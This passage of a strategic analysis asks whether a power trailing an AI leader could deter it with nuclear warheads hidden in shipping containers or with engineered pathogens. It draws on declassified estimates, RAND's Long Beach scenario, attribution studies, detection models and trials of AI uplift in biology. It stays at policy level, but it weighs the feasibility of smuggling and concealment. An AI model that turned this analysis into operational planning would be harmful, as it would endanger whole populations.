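American intelligence agencies studied the question repeatedly during the Cold War. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) summarises four of their declassified estimates. The first, from 1951, examined how vulnerable the United States was to a covert Soviet attack before a formal outbreak of war. By 1960 the agencies accepted that the Soviet Union could carry out such an attack but called it "most unlikely" unless Moscow had already decided to start a general war.

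The reasoning is clearest in the CIA's *The Clandestine Introduction of Weapons of Mass Destruction into the US* (1968). By then the Soviet Union had so many missiles that a few hidden bombs would have added little to an attack. Soviet leaders had to weigh this small gain against the risk that the United States would find a bomb, become certain they planned to attack, and strike first. They could not avoid this risk by waiting for a crisis to plant the bombs, because to be ready for an unexpected war the bombs would have to stay on American soil indefinitely, and an agent might defect in that time.

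China's case was different because it had no missile that could reach the United States, though it had tested its first bomb in 1964. It also had reason to fear that American missile defences would make its first long-range missiles less effective. In their 1968 estimate, the agencies therefore thought that Beijing might want hidden weapons to deter an American attack. They still judged an attempt unlikely, because the threat might not deter the United States and discovery might provoke the attack that China feared. In 1970 the agencies also considered whether China might plant a bomb that looked Soviet in order to start a crisis or war between the two superpowers. Richelson notes that this was also a theme of novels and films at the time.

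A trailing power with a large missile force is in the position of the Soviet Union in 1968. If an AI leader made those missiles unreliable, the trailing power would be in China's position instead. The first reason for Soviet restraint would then disappear, but the second would remain and might grow stronger, because a leader that could destroy most of its rival's arsenal would have less to fear from striking first than the United States had in 1968.

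These estimates are informed guesses about other governments' intentions, and such guesses have been badly wrong before. In September 1962 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the missiles were already arriving. Since 1968 no state has been found to have hidden a nuclear weapon in a rival's territory. This supports the estimates, although only the state responsible would know if it had succeeded.

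### In what sense the weapon is cheap

Shipping a container across an ocean usually costs a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of making a nuclear weapon to put in it. The American wartime programme cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and most of it went on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that fissile material is difficult to acquire and that making it has required large, visible plants. These obstacles have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine.

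Hiding a weapon in a shipping container therefore saves a state without nuclear weapons only the cost of delivery, which is the last and smallest part of the total. An established nuclear power has already paid for the rest. By common estimates, Russia has about 2,600 warheads in its stockpile beyond those on missiles and at bomber bases, so diverting ten would barely reduce its missile strength. For North Korea, ten warheads would be a fifth of its arsenal. Either state would save the price of the missile and of the submarine or silo that protects it, but would have to spend some of that money on agents and planning, as Ukraine did for its raid on Russian airfields.

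Unlike missile defence, a system that checks every container costs about the same whether there is one bomb to find or 50. The trailing power therefore can't exhaust the leader's budget by sending more bombs, although doing so would improve its chance of getting at least one through. The cost of the system does depend on how much the leader trades.

### Scanning every container

In *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (2006), Charles Meade and Roger Molander of RAND, an American research institute, estimate that 20,000 containers were unloaded each day in the United States, which had 361 working seaports. That is about 7.3 million containers a year. WORLD's *Balancing act*, from around the same time, gives a range of 8 to 15 million, depending on whether one counts containers as 40 or 20 feet long. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach alone took in over 7.2 million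 20-foot units in 2010, according to Wallin. By 2024, American imports had reached about 28 million such units, by industry counts.

In 2007, Congress required every shipping container bound for the United States to be scanned at the foreign port, before loading. The requirement strengthened a port security law from the previous year and appears in the U.S. Code under *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*. *Screening* means assessing information about a shipment to decide whether it looks suspicious, which American officials already did for cargo in general. *Scanning* means examining the container itself with imaging equipment and radiation detectors. The location matters because an American port is itself a likely target, and scanning a container after it arrives would be too late to protect the port.

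The deadline was 1 July 2012, but the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security postpone it for two years at a time. Janet Napolitano granted the first extension, telling Congress in May 2012 that going ahead would seriously disrupt trade and that foreign ports lacked the space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, granted a second in 2014. In a letter that the port authorities' association AAPA quotes, he called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of public money even in the long term. The association and some 70 other organisations backed him. A third extension followed in 2016, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect all inbound*. Two years later Congress told the department to invite proposals for new scanning technology at least every five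 years until it achieved full implementation (U.S. Code, 2021). The department has relied mainly on screening and on American inspectors in foreign ports, who examine the shipments that look riskiest.

Napolitano testified that scanning all cargo could cost more than $12 billion, according to *Johnson latest DHS secretary to waive 100 percent cargo screening mandate*. That is a large sum for a border agency, but it is about 1% of what the Congressional Budget Office expects a national missile defence to cost and about 1.2% of the trillion-dollar loss that RAND estimated for one explosion. On those figures alone, scanning would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of a single such attack by more than 1.2 percentage points over its lifetime. This calculation leaves out delays to trade, which were Napolitano's first objection and could easily cost more than the equipment.

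The waivers are therefore weak evidence that a leader could not protect its ports. Officials were weighing a burden on trade against a terrorist attack that most of them considered unlikely. A government that believed a great power was planning to ship warheads to its cities would accept far more disruption. An AI leader would also have robots to rebuild cramped terminals, and might produce enough of the world's output to dictate terms to foreign ports. Fewer foreign containers would arrive if it had cut trade to stop its technology from spreading, as Davidson thinks a would-be dominant power might have to. But a leader that sold AI and robots to the whole world would face more traffic than any country does now.

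### An explosion at Long Beach

In a RAND report, Meade and Molander examine what would happen if terrorists set off a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb, slightly smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, in a shipping container on a pier at Long Beach. They say the probability of such an attack is impossible to calculate and their scenario is not a prediction. The scenario grew out of a 2004 exercise for the Department of Homeland Security. According to RAND testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the exercise included senior officials, emergency services and the owners of critical infrastructure.

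The researchers calculated the physical effects of the first 72 hours after the explosion, using published research on nuclear explosions and public data on the region's population, buildings and winds. Later effects depended too much on human decisions for calculation to be useful, so the researchers ran strategic games in which people from the insurance and property industries and from Congress heard how the disaster was unfolding and said how they would respond.

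In the scenario, 60,000 people die at once or soon afterwards. Another 150,000 are exposed to dangerous radiation and need treatment, and six million try to leave the Los Angeles region. Fallout makes 500 square kilometres uninhabitable for 10 to 20 years, so two to three million people need new homes. Both ports are destroyed. The western United States runs short of petrol because the refineries around Long Beach supply about a third of the petrol used west of the Rocky Mountains.

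Meade and Molander put the direct costs at about $1 trillion, compared with $50 billion to $100 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call the figures notional.

| Loss | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 homes | $300 billion | $500,000 per home |
| 3 million people evacuated for three years | $300 billion | $100 per person per day |
| 1 billion square feet of commercial space | $200 billion | $200 per square foot |
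| Port and nearby infrastructure | $100 billion | A single overall estimate |
| 200,000 workers' compensation claims | $80 billion | $400,000 per claim |
| 60,000 lives | $20 billion | $350,000 in life insurance per person |

The total is a poor measure of what the country would have lost, because it values each life at an average insurance payment. American regulators currently use about $13 million per life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the deaths alone would amount to nearly $800 billion.

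A trillion dollars was about 7% of a year's American output in 2006. After inflation, the same loss would be about $1.6 trillion now, or nearly three weeks' output. For a leader whose economy had grown tenfold in an industrial explosion, it would be only about two days' output, if the bomb destroyed no more than it would today. But a richer country would have more valuable buildings and machines around its ports. If everything in the region were worth ten times as much, the loss would also be ten times larger, and would take the same share of output as it would today. The share would fall only if new industry were built away from the old cities, which seems likely for solar farms and robot factories that need few human workers.

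Economic growth would make hidden bombs a weaker threat to a country's industry but not to its people, because robots can multiply an economy without adding to its population. 60,000 deaths, slightly more than the number of Americans who died in the Vietnam War, would be as large a share of the country as they are now. A great power's attack could kill many more, since its warheads are often at least ten times as powerful as the bomb in RAND's scenario.

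RAND's games also suggested that much of the economic harm would come from the government's own response. Officials would fear a second bomb and could rule one out only by closing every American port. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handled 30% of the country's seaborne imports, and all American ports together accounted for 7.5% of world trade. Even if the government wanted ports to reopen, insurers might refuse to cover them and dock workers might have fled. A country leading in AI could lose far more than one harbour if it depended on imported chips or minerals, while a self-sufficient one could keep its ports closed for months with much less damage.

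### The drawbacks for a great power

A government that secretly sends a nuclear warhead abroad gives up much of the control it has over bombers, which it can recall, and missiles, which it can keep in their silos for decades. The warhead would be far from the officers and safeguards that normally protect it, in the hands of a few agents who might defect, lose contact with home or act without orders. The government would also find it hard to bring the weapon back if relations improved.

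Discovery becomes more likely with every device and every year. Suppose that the leader has an independent 2% chance of finding each device each year. If ten devices are hidden, its chance of finding at least one is about 18% in the first year and 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) within ten years. Although using more missiles helps the attacker in a missile attack, hiding more devices in peacetime helps the defender, because one discovery may be enough to start a crisis.

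The nearest precedent is the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, imposed a naval blockade and came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Cuba was a Soviet ally and had agreed to take the missiles. A warhead in an American city would be a much graver provocation, and American leaders would have little reason to believe it was there only to deter them.

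If a trailing power kept its warheads at home and shipped them only after a war had begun, the leader would already have stopped trading with it and would be searching all other cargo. A covert weapon is therefore better suited to starting a war than to providing a secure second strike, which must work after an attack. The 1960 estimate was right to treat such weapons as plausible mainly for starting a war.

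A trailing power might also struggle to convince the leader that it had hidden a bomb. The United States formed its Nuclear Emergency Search Team in 1974, after someone threatened to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless he received $200,000. By 1996 the team had evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents. According to Richelson, only a dozen required it to deploy, and the others were hoaxes. A government could easily dismiss one more claim of a hidden bomb, and any proof would help it find the device.

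### Who would get the blame

A covert bomb may not keep its owner anonymous, because the more people a terrorist attack kills, the more often investigators establish who carried it out. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) examines whether a state could give terrorists a bomb and escape retaliation. It uses the record of conventional terrorism because no one has ever carried out a nuclear terrorist attack. *Article Review 25* (Leah, 2013), a review of that article, puts the rate of attribution, or identifying the attacker, at 40% to 45% for terrorist attacks in general. For attacks that killed at least 100 people, the rate was 73%. For attacks on the United States or a major ally that killed at least ten, it was 97%, or 36 out of 37, according to *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013).

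Knowing the terrorist group would usually reveal its sponsor. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and most groups have no more than one or two sponsors. Lieber and Press found that Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They also think the debate focuses too much on nuclear forensics, which traces the material in a bomb to the plant that made it. In their *International Security* policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they write that most past successes in identifying attackers came from intercepted calls, informers, ordinary police work and tips from allies.

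This is strong evidence against anonymity, but with only 37 attacks in the sample, the true rate could be as low as about 86%. Many terrorist groups also want credit for their attacks, while a state's own agents would take more care to hide their part. The explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022 show how hard it can be to identify who was responsible. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in early 2024 without naming a culprit, and German prosecutors have since pursued Ukrainian suspects. Leah adds that Lieber and Press assume the material came from a state, when it might come from a renegade such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes a similar point in its title.

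A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* asked whether a government could blame an attack on a rogue part of its own security services. Press replied that no sane ruler would risk his country on the hope that his enemies would show mercy after tracing the bomb to him. The argument is even stronger in a contest between two great powers, because the leading power would immediately suspect its main rival. The trailing power could not expect to cripple it with a secret attack and avoid the consequences.

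Easy attribution doesn't weaken a deterrent, though, because the target has to know who is making the threat. The greater danger is that the leading power would blame the trailing power for someone else's bomb, since a country that had openly threatened to use hidden weapons would be the obvious suspect. American analysts feared this kind of mistake in 1970, when they imagined a Chinese weapon made to look Soviet.

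### Whether AI helps those who hide or those who search

Allison and Herzog describe a technological race over nuclear "(in)visibility", between tools that help states build nuclear weapons in secret and tools that expose them. AI contributes to both, because it can give a small team some of the expertise that once required experienced weapons scientists, and can search satellite images, financial records and shipping data for signs of a secret programme.

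They measure the balance with an index,

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is the ability of secret programmes to avoid detection, D is the ability of others to detect them and t is time in years. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which reflects a general view that searchers are well ahead today. P then rises smoothly, quickly at first and more slowly as it nears a ceiling of 120. D rises only in steps, because governments have tended to improve their methods after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the ordinary case it gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7. Allison and Herzog also consider a large early investment, a detection "moonshot", that adds 12 points in year 1 and ten each in years 3 and 6.

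The table gives the chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected over ten years. The estimates assume that one secret attempt begins every 20 years on average. In a second version, states try up to four times as often once hiding a programme becomes much easier.

| Time for hiders' tools to double | Ordinary detection | With moonshot | Ordinary detection, more states try | With moonshot, more states try |
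|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Near 0% | 16% | Near 0% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly removes the risk if AI progresses slowly, but helps much less if hiders' tools double every seven months. By the formula for P, hiders would overtake ordinary detection after about 13 months. The moonshot would delay this by only about four months, and its later steps would come when hiders were already far ahead. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would gain more by controlling the spread of the technology or giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

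The paper presents the model as a way to organise thinking, and readers should not rely heavily on its numbers. The model gives every programme at least a 10% chance of detection. The paper says that raising this minimum to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its own equation implies a reduction of only about 6%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that hiders improve continuously while searchers improve in occasional steps. That assumption is reasonable for international inspectors, who need money and consent from many governments, but it fits an AI leader poorly, because the leader would have the best AI and could update its surveillance as often as it liked.

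The model deals with secret weapons programmes. A great power that already has warheads doesn't need such a programme, so AI's ability to help make a bomb helps it little. The leader would have to find a secret operation among millions of ordinary shipments and messages, and AI is good at that kind of search. The trailing power could use AI to deceive the searchers, but it would have to keep deceiving them for years, against a rival with better systems. AI therefore probably favours the searcher in the case of smuggled warheads, though no published test has settled this.

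If AI did make secret nuclear programmes much easier, it would affect a contest between great powers indirectly, by making attacks harder to attribute. Attribution is easy partly because so few states have nuclear weapons. If several states had secret nuclear weapons, the leader could no longer be sure that a bomb in its port came from its main rival, and might retaliate against the wrong country.

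## Engineered pathogens as a deterrent between great powers

A nuclear weapon hidden in a port could destroy one city, but a contagious disease could reach every city in a country without setting off radiation detectors. COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans, twenty times as many people as die in RAND's scenario at Long Beach. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put its cost to the United States at about $16 trillion, counting damage to health as well as lost output. A trailing power that could no longer rely on its missiles might therefore turn to a pathogen instead. But the political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004) that pathogens lack most of the qualities, other than lethality, that make nuclear weapons good deterrents.

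### How a pathogen differs from a warhead

A pathogen's value as a deterrent depends heavily on whether it is contagious. A non-contagious pathogen harms only the people the attack reaches, while a contagious one spreads from them to others.

| | Nuclear warhead | Non-contagious pathogen | Contagious pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new programme | Billions of dollars | Hundreds of millions or more | Hundreds of millions or more |
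| Time until most of the harm | Minutes to weeks | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Predictability | High | Low | Very low |
| Control after release | Harm stays mostly near the target | Harm stays mostly near the target | Almost none |
| Harm to the owner's people | Small, if only a few explode | Small | Possibly as bad as the target's |
| Proof of ownership | Tests, parades, visible launchers | Proof helps the rival prepare | Proof helps the rival prepare |

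A contagious pathogen is cheap for the harm it could do because the disease spreads by itself, but for the same reason its owner can't stop it from spreading to the owner's own country. A non-contagious pathogen avoids this danger, but its owner would have to attack many places to threaten a whole country. That takes a large force, which the leading power could find or intercept, so the trailing power would face much the same problem as it does with its missiles.

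In 2015 the global catastrophe researcher Seth Baum proposed non-contagious weapons as a possible replacement for nuclear arms, because they could threaten large populations without risking a nuclear winter or a pandemic. In a reply titled *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Koblentz (2015) argued that two weapons with similar death tolls need not have similar political effects.

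A pathogen's slowness matters less for deterrence than on the battlefield, because a state threatening to punish a whole population can wait for the weapon to work, while an army trying to take a hill that day cannot. The delay still gives the victim time to treat and isolate people, and a government facing conquest might fall before its retaliation had any effect.

A pathogen's one real advantage over a missile is that it is harder to find. A country leading in AI might learn to track the submarines and trucks that carry missiles, but a biological programme needs no silos or launchers and looks much like ordinary medical research. Even if that country destroyed every missile, it could never be sure it had destroyed every laboratory, so the weapon might survive a first strike. But Koblentz argues that secrecy is fragile protection, because a single defector can reveal the programme without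 its owner knowing.

### Why the United States stopped and the Soviet Union did not

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. Earlier that month, the government paper *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* noted that biological agents act too slowly to be of much use when a commander wants rapid results, and that their effects are difficult to confine to a target area. The administration gave similar reasons in public, calling the weapons' consequences unpredictable and uncontrollable and their military value low.

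Koblentz adds two reasons that had more to do with American power. Officials had concluded that biological weapons were destructive and fairly easy to obtain, so an American programme might encourage others to copy it. The United States also had nuclear weapons, which could already kill civilians in huge numbers and deter a biological attack. It was giving up weapons that might have been more useful to poorer enemies. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a trailing power would do if its nuclear weapons no longer worked. Thomas Schelling called biological weapons "ridiculous weapons that nobody is interested in having", but Koblentz thinks Schelling was generalising from a country that had better options.

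In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but has no provisions for checking compliance. At about the same time, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By common estimates, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

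The Soviet government gave the programme a higher security classification than its nuclear weapons. In 1970 American agencies reported that useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiles was "nonexistent". Western governments learned the true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. They then doubled their estimate of the number of facilities. The largest biological arsenal in history can therefore have had little effect on American decisions for most of the Cold War, because American leaders did not know its size. An open threat would have meant admitting a breach of the treaty. The scholar John Steinbruner suggested that Soviet planners may instead have wanted the weapons to weaken Western European cities before an army occupied them.

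Secrecy also weakened governments' control of these programmes. When Mikhail Gorbachev ordered a halt to the Soviet programme in 1990, the head of Biopreparat inserted a loophole in the decree and then withheld the decree from his institutes. In South Africa, the managers of a programme that ran from 1981 to 1993 misled two presidents about its purpose. A deterrent is safer when the head of government knows what it consists of and can stop it.

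Two smaller states tried to deter with weapons that their opponents knew little or nothing about. North Korea behaved aggressively in the late 1960s, reportedly because it believed that its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and reacted forcefully. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, and authorized the missile commanders to fire if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. The United States and Israel did not learn of this until 1995.

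Saddam Hussein had claimed to have missiles that could carry biological weapons, a statement that the Washington Institute's *The Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (1991) called dramatic but ambiguous. American commanders knew enough to immunise part of their force against the main Iraqi agents, so the little information that leaked helped the defence more than it helped Iraq.

Russia's intentions today are unclear. According to *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021), Vladimir Putin predicted in 2012 that new kinds of weapon, including some based on genetics, would eclipse nuclear weapons over the next half-century and be more politically acceptable. Construction followed at more than two dozen institutes that had belonged to the Soviet chemical and biological weapons establishment. The construction is weak evidence of weapons work, but the US State Department has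 said since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Russia denies it. If the programme exists, Russia has again chosen to keep its weapons work secret rather than use it as an open threat.

### Can an uncertain weapon deter?

The historical cases show that secret weapons don't deter. No great power has tried to deter others with a declared weapon, so the cases don't show whether that would work. Koblentz's three-part argument covers declared weapons too.

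The effects of a pathogen are hard to predict. Scientists understand nuclear explosions well after hundreds of tests, but a state could not test a biological weapon realistically without experimenting on large numbers of people. An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by choosing when to strike, while a retaliating state may have no choice of time or place.

The target can also defend itself with vaccines before an attack and treatment that can save many people afterwards. Koblentz argues that a defender need not keep all these defences ready at all times, because the mere possibility of them makes the attacker less sure of doing unacceptable damage.

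His third point follows from the second. The attacker relies on surprise, because defences work better when the defender knows what is coming. A credible threat would require details about the weapon, and those details would help the target prepare. The superpowers could parade their missiles during the Cold War because seeing them did not help the other side defend against them.

Susan Martin, whom Koblentz mainly argues against, expects biological weapons to let even small states deter threats to their vital interests. In her formula, which Howard (2016) reproduces, an aggressor multiplies the losses it would suffer from attacking by the likelihood of suffering them, then compares the result with what it hopes to gain. If the potential losses are large enough, even a low likelihood of suffering them is enough to deter an attack. For example, if a leader sees a one-in-ten chance that retaliation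 would kill two million of their people, the expected loss is 200,000 lives, more than three times the deaths in RAND's port scenario.

Koblentz replies, in effect, that the leader can reduce both the chance that a biological attack succeeds and the deaths if it does. If better warning halves that chance, and treatments and protective equipment cut the deaths by nine tenths, the expected loss falls to 10,000. A rich and technically advanced leader is well placed to do this. It can also lower the chance that a nuclear warhead hits, but it can do much less to reduce the deaths if one does.

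Martin's argument keeps some of its force because the leader would also be uncertain. A disease might do far more or far less harm than its owner expected, and no exercise could prove that the defences would hold. A cautious government might well decide that conquest wasn't worth the risk. But a trailing power that had to rely on the weapon for its survival could not count on its opponent being cautious. Howard's conclusion that such weapons are unreliable at best and mainly deter biological attacks seems about right.

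The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the closest thing to a test of this deterrent. American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had stocks of biological agents and a larger programme than in 1991. This belief did not deter the United States, and Iraq's suspected weapons were the main justification for the war. American forces immunised more than 500,000 personnel against one of the diseases they feared. However, Iraq had little means of reaching the American population, so a great power might expect its opponent to be more cautious.

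### When nobody knows who did it

*Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* argues that engineered weapons would be so hard to detect and attribute that they threaten the foundations of deterrence. That would make it harder to deter others from using them, but it does not make them good deterrents for their owner, who gains nothing from an anonymous threat.

A biological attack is much harder to attribute than a nuclear explosion. In 2004 Koblentz noted that the FBI had not found whoever posted letters containing a pathogen to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an American army laboratory, who died before any trial. In 2011 a National Academies panel found that the genetic evidence alone was not enough to establish where the material came from. Years after COVID-19 appeared, American intelligence agencies still disagreed about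 whether it began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

The Nautilus Institute's *Asia Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence* warns that governments might mistake natural outbreaks for attacks, or that attackers might use an outbreak as cover, and that either could lead to nuclear escalation. An openly declared biological deterrent would increase this danger. New diseases appear every few years, and if a trailing power had announced that it held biological weapons, the leading state would have to consider whether each new outbreak on its territory was an attack. A third party could then start a war between the two by releasing a disease of its own.

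### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

Much of the belief that pathogens are a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons goes back to one set of figures, which Koblentz quotes from the United Nations' *Chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons and the effects of their possible use* (1969). The estimated cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre was $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological. Koblentz adds in a footnote that nobody knows how they were worked out.

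According to the N.Z. Press Association's July 1969 article *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, the experts behind the UN report found that chemical and biological weapons were not a cheap substitute for other kinds, although even a developing country could acquire them if it tried. Later writers drew a different conclusion from the report. The $1 figure is plausible, if at all, only for the material in a weapon. It can hardly include the cost of years of research, secure laboratories, a means of delivery and protection for the attacker's own people.

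Figures for whole programmes are a better guide. In 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the cost of Iraq's biological programme at $100 million to $200 million. Any great power could easily afford that, and a nuclear programme would cost much more. But Iraq's weapons deterred nobody, and the Soviet Union needed an organisation hundreds of times larger than a single laboratory because it wanted more dependable weapons.

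*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) traces the phrase in its title to the late 1940s. The phrase caught on in the 1960s, after Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen, and by the 1980s American officials were using it routinely. In 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said that ten foreign countries had or might have biological weapons programmes. Poor Toulabi argues that officials repeatedly exaggerated such counts. Inspectors who entered Libya after 2003 found that its long-suspected biological programme did not exist. This casts doubt on a figure that Koblentz uses, that the number of states suspected of developing biological weapons rose from four to thirteen after 1972.

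Poor countries have not been especially keen on biological weapons either. The early programmes belonged to industrial powers such as Germany, France, Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang tested statistically whether states treat chemical and biological weapons as alternatives to nuclear ones. They found that states seeking one kind tended to seek the others too, but that owning nuclear weapons made a state less interested in chemical and biological ones. The second finding gives some support to the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" and suggests that a great power might turn to pathogens if it lost confidence in its warheads. Toulabi objects that their data include programmes that never existed.

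### What AI changes

Most of the cost of pathogen weapons is expertise, so AI that supplies expertise might make them cheaper. The best public evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the largest public randomised trial of whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners with this kind of laboratory work. Earlier trials had ten or fewer participants or were very short. Some of the 153 novices in this trial could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others could use only the internet. Few in either group completed the core task, with 5.2% succeeding in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group.

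With groups of about 77 people, those percentages amount to four successes against five. A trial this small would probably miss even a doubling of the success rate, so it rules out only a dramatic effect. The AI group also did slightly better on most individual steps. Models have improved a great deal since, and as of October 2026 no one had published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones.

Developers have become more worried. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, treats the model as "High" in biological capability, partly as a precaution. OpenAI defines that level by how much a model could help people with only basic training. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that the model had not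 crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both companies were assessing their own products.

Anthropic's statement is more relevant to states than the trial is. A government would staff a weapons programme with trained biologists, who already have the skills that the volunteers lacked, and it could give them years of time, good equipment and the chance to fail repeatedly. If AI helped beginners enormously, it would matter greatly for terrorism but hardly at all for Russia or China. A model that is no use to a beginner might still save an expert months of work. Company safeguards would not hold back a great power, because it could train its own models.

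Using AI to improve laboratory work does not solve the problems that Koblentz identified. AI could let a state run its programme with fewer staff, and so with fewer potential defectors like those who exposed the Soviet programme. That would make the programme easier to hide, but for deterrence the state's difficulty is revealing it safely. AI might also predict the effects of a release more accurately, but the state still could not check those predictions without a realistic test.

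*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly treats AI-assisted pathogens as a danger from terrorists and small pariah states, and proposes keeping advanced chips and models out of their hands. It bases deterrence between great powers on the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI projects.

### What it costs to protect a population

Koblentz wrote that the balance in biological warfare strongly favours the attacker. In 2003 a new vaccine against a biological weapon cost $300 million to $400 million and took eight to ten years to develop, while the weapon took two to three. One vaccine could cost more than Iraq's entire biological weapons programme. But most national programmes had concentrated on 10 to 15 agents. Vaccines against 15 agents, at $400 million each, would have cost $6 billion, or about $11 billion in today's money. That is roughly 1% of the Pentagon's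 2026 budget request, so a country leading in AI could pay for the vaccines even if they cost more than the weapons. The greater obstacles were the time needed to develop them and the chance that a rival would choose a different agent.

COVID-19 shortened estimates of how long it takes to develop a vaccine. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within days, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December. The American government's vaccine programme committed roughly $18 billion that year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

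A lead in AI research would shorten vaccine development less than one might hope. If designing a vaccine takes days, instant design would save only days. Most of the 11 months it took to develop the first COVID-19 vaccines went on testing them in people, and AI would not make immune systems respond faster. AI could do more before an outbreak, by helping researchers prepare and test vaccines against whole families of viruses. An industrial lead would help more once a vaccine existed, by speeding up production. Much of the world had to wait through 2021 for factories to make enough doses.

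The other defences give a country more time to produce a vaccine. Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues estimated in 2023 that genetic testing of patients at hospitals serving 30% of Americans would cost $400 million to $800 million a year and have a 95% chance of detecting a new respiratory disease like COVID-19 after about 79 infections. Suppose a country detects an outbreak at 100 infections and needs 100 days to produce a vaccine. If cases double every five days, they double 20 times, which gives about 100 million infections. If protective equipment and cleaner air slow the doubling time to ten days, cases double only ten times, which gives about 100,000. The first figure is too high because real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but the comparison shows that even a modest reduction in spread could prevent a large number of infections.

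Both measures, respirators and cleaner indoor air, depend mostly on manufacturing. A reusable respirator costs about $30, so one for every American would cost around $10 billion. American commercial buildings have nearly 100 billion square feet of floor space. At a guess of $2 per square foot for filters or germ-killing lamps, equipping them would cost about $200 billion, a sixth of the CBO's estimate for a national missile defence. Koblentz saw promise in filtered buildings because the protection is continuous and works against any agent, but thought
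 their expense explained why few existed outside the armed forces. Cheap robot labour would largely remove that obstacle. A rival would also gain little by switching to a different pathogen, because the same filters would still work.

Funding defenses against engineered pathogens does not guarantee that people will use them. Before the Iraq war, the American government planned to vaccinate 440,000 civilian health workers against smallpox but reached fewer than 40,000. People also dislike wearing masks for long periods, and stored respirators protect no one until people learn that an attack has begun and put them on.

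An automated economy would also be harder to disrupt, because pathogens do not damage machines. In 2020 governments had to choose between closing workplaces and letting people fall ill. A leading country with robots in its factories, farms and warehouses could tell most people to stay at home for months and still supply them, and its output might barely fall. A pathogen would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the industrial lead, and its owner could threaten only the lives of the leading country's people.

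### Protecting only one's own people

A trailing power could avoid much of the difficulty by immunizing its own population first, since it would know which pathogen it planned to use and could prepare a vaccine in advance. But a government cannot secretly vaccinate more than 100 million people against a disease that nobody has. The leading power would ask why it was doing so, and once its agents obtained a dose, its scientists could work out what the vaccine was for and begin making their own. The pathogen might also evolve to evade the vaccine. Within a year of the first COVID-19 vaccines, a variant that infected many vaccinated people was spreading.

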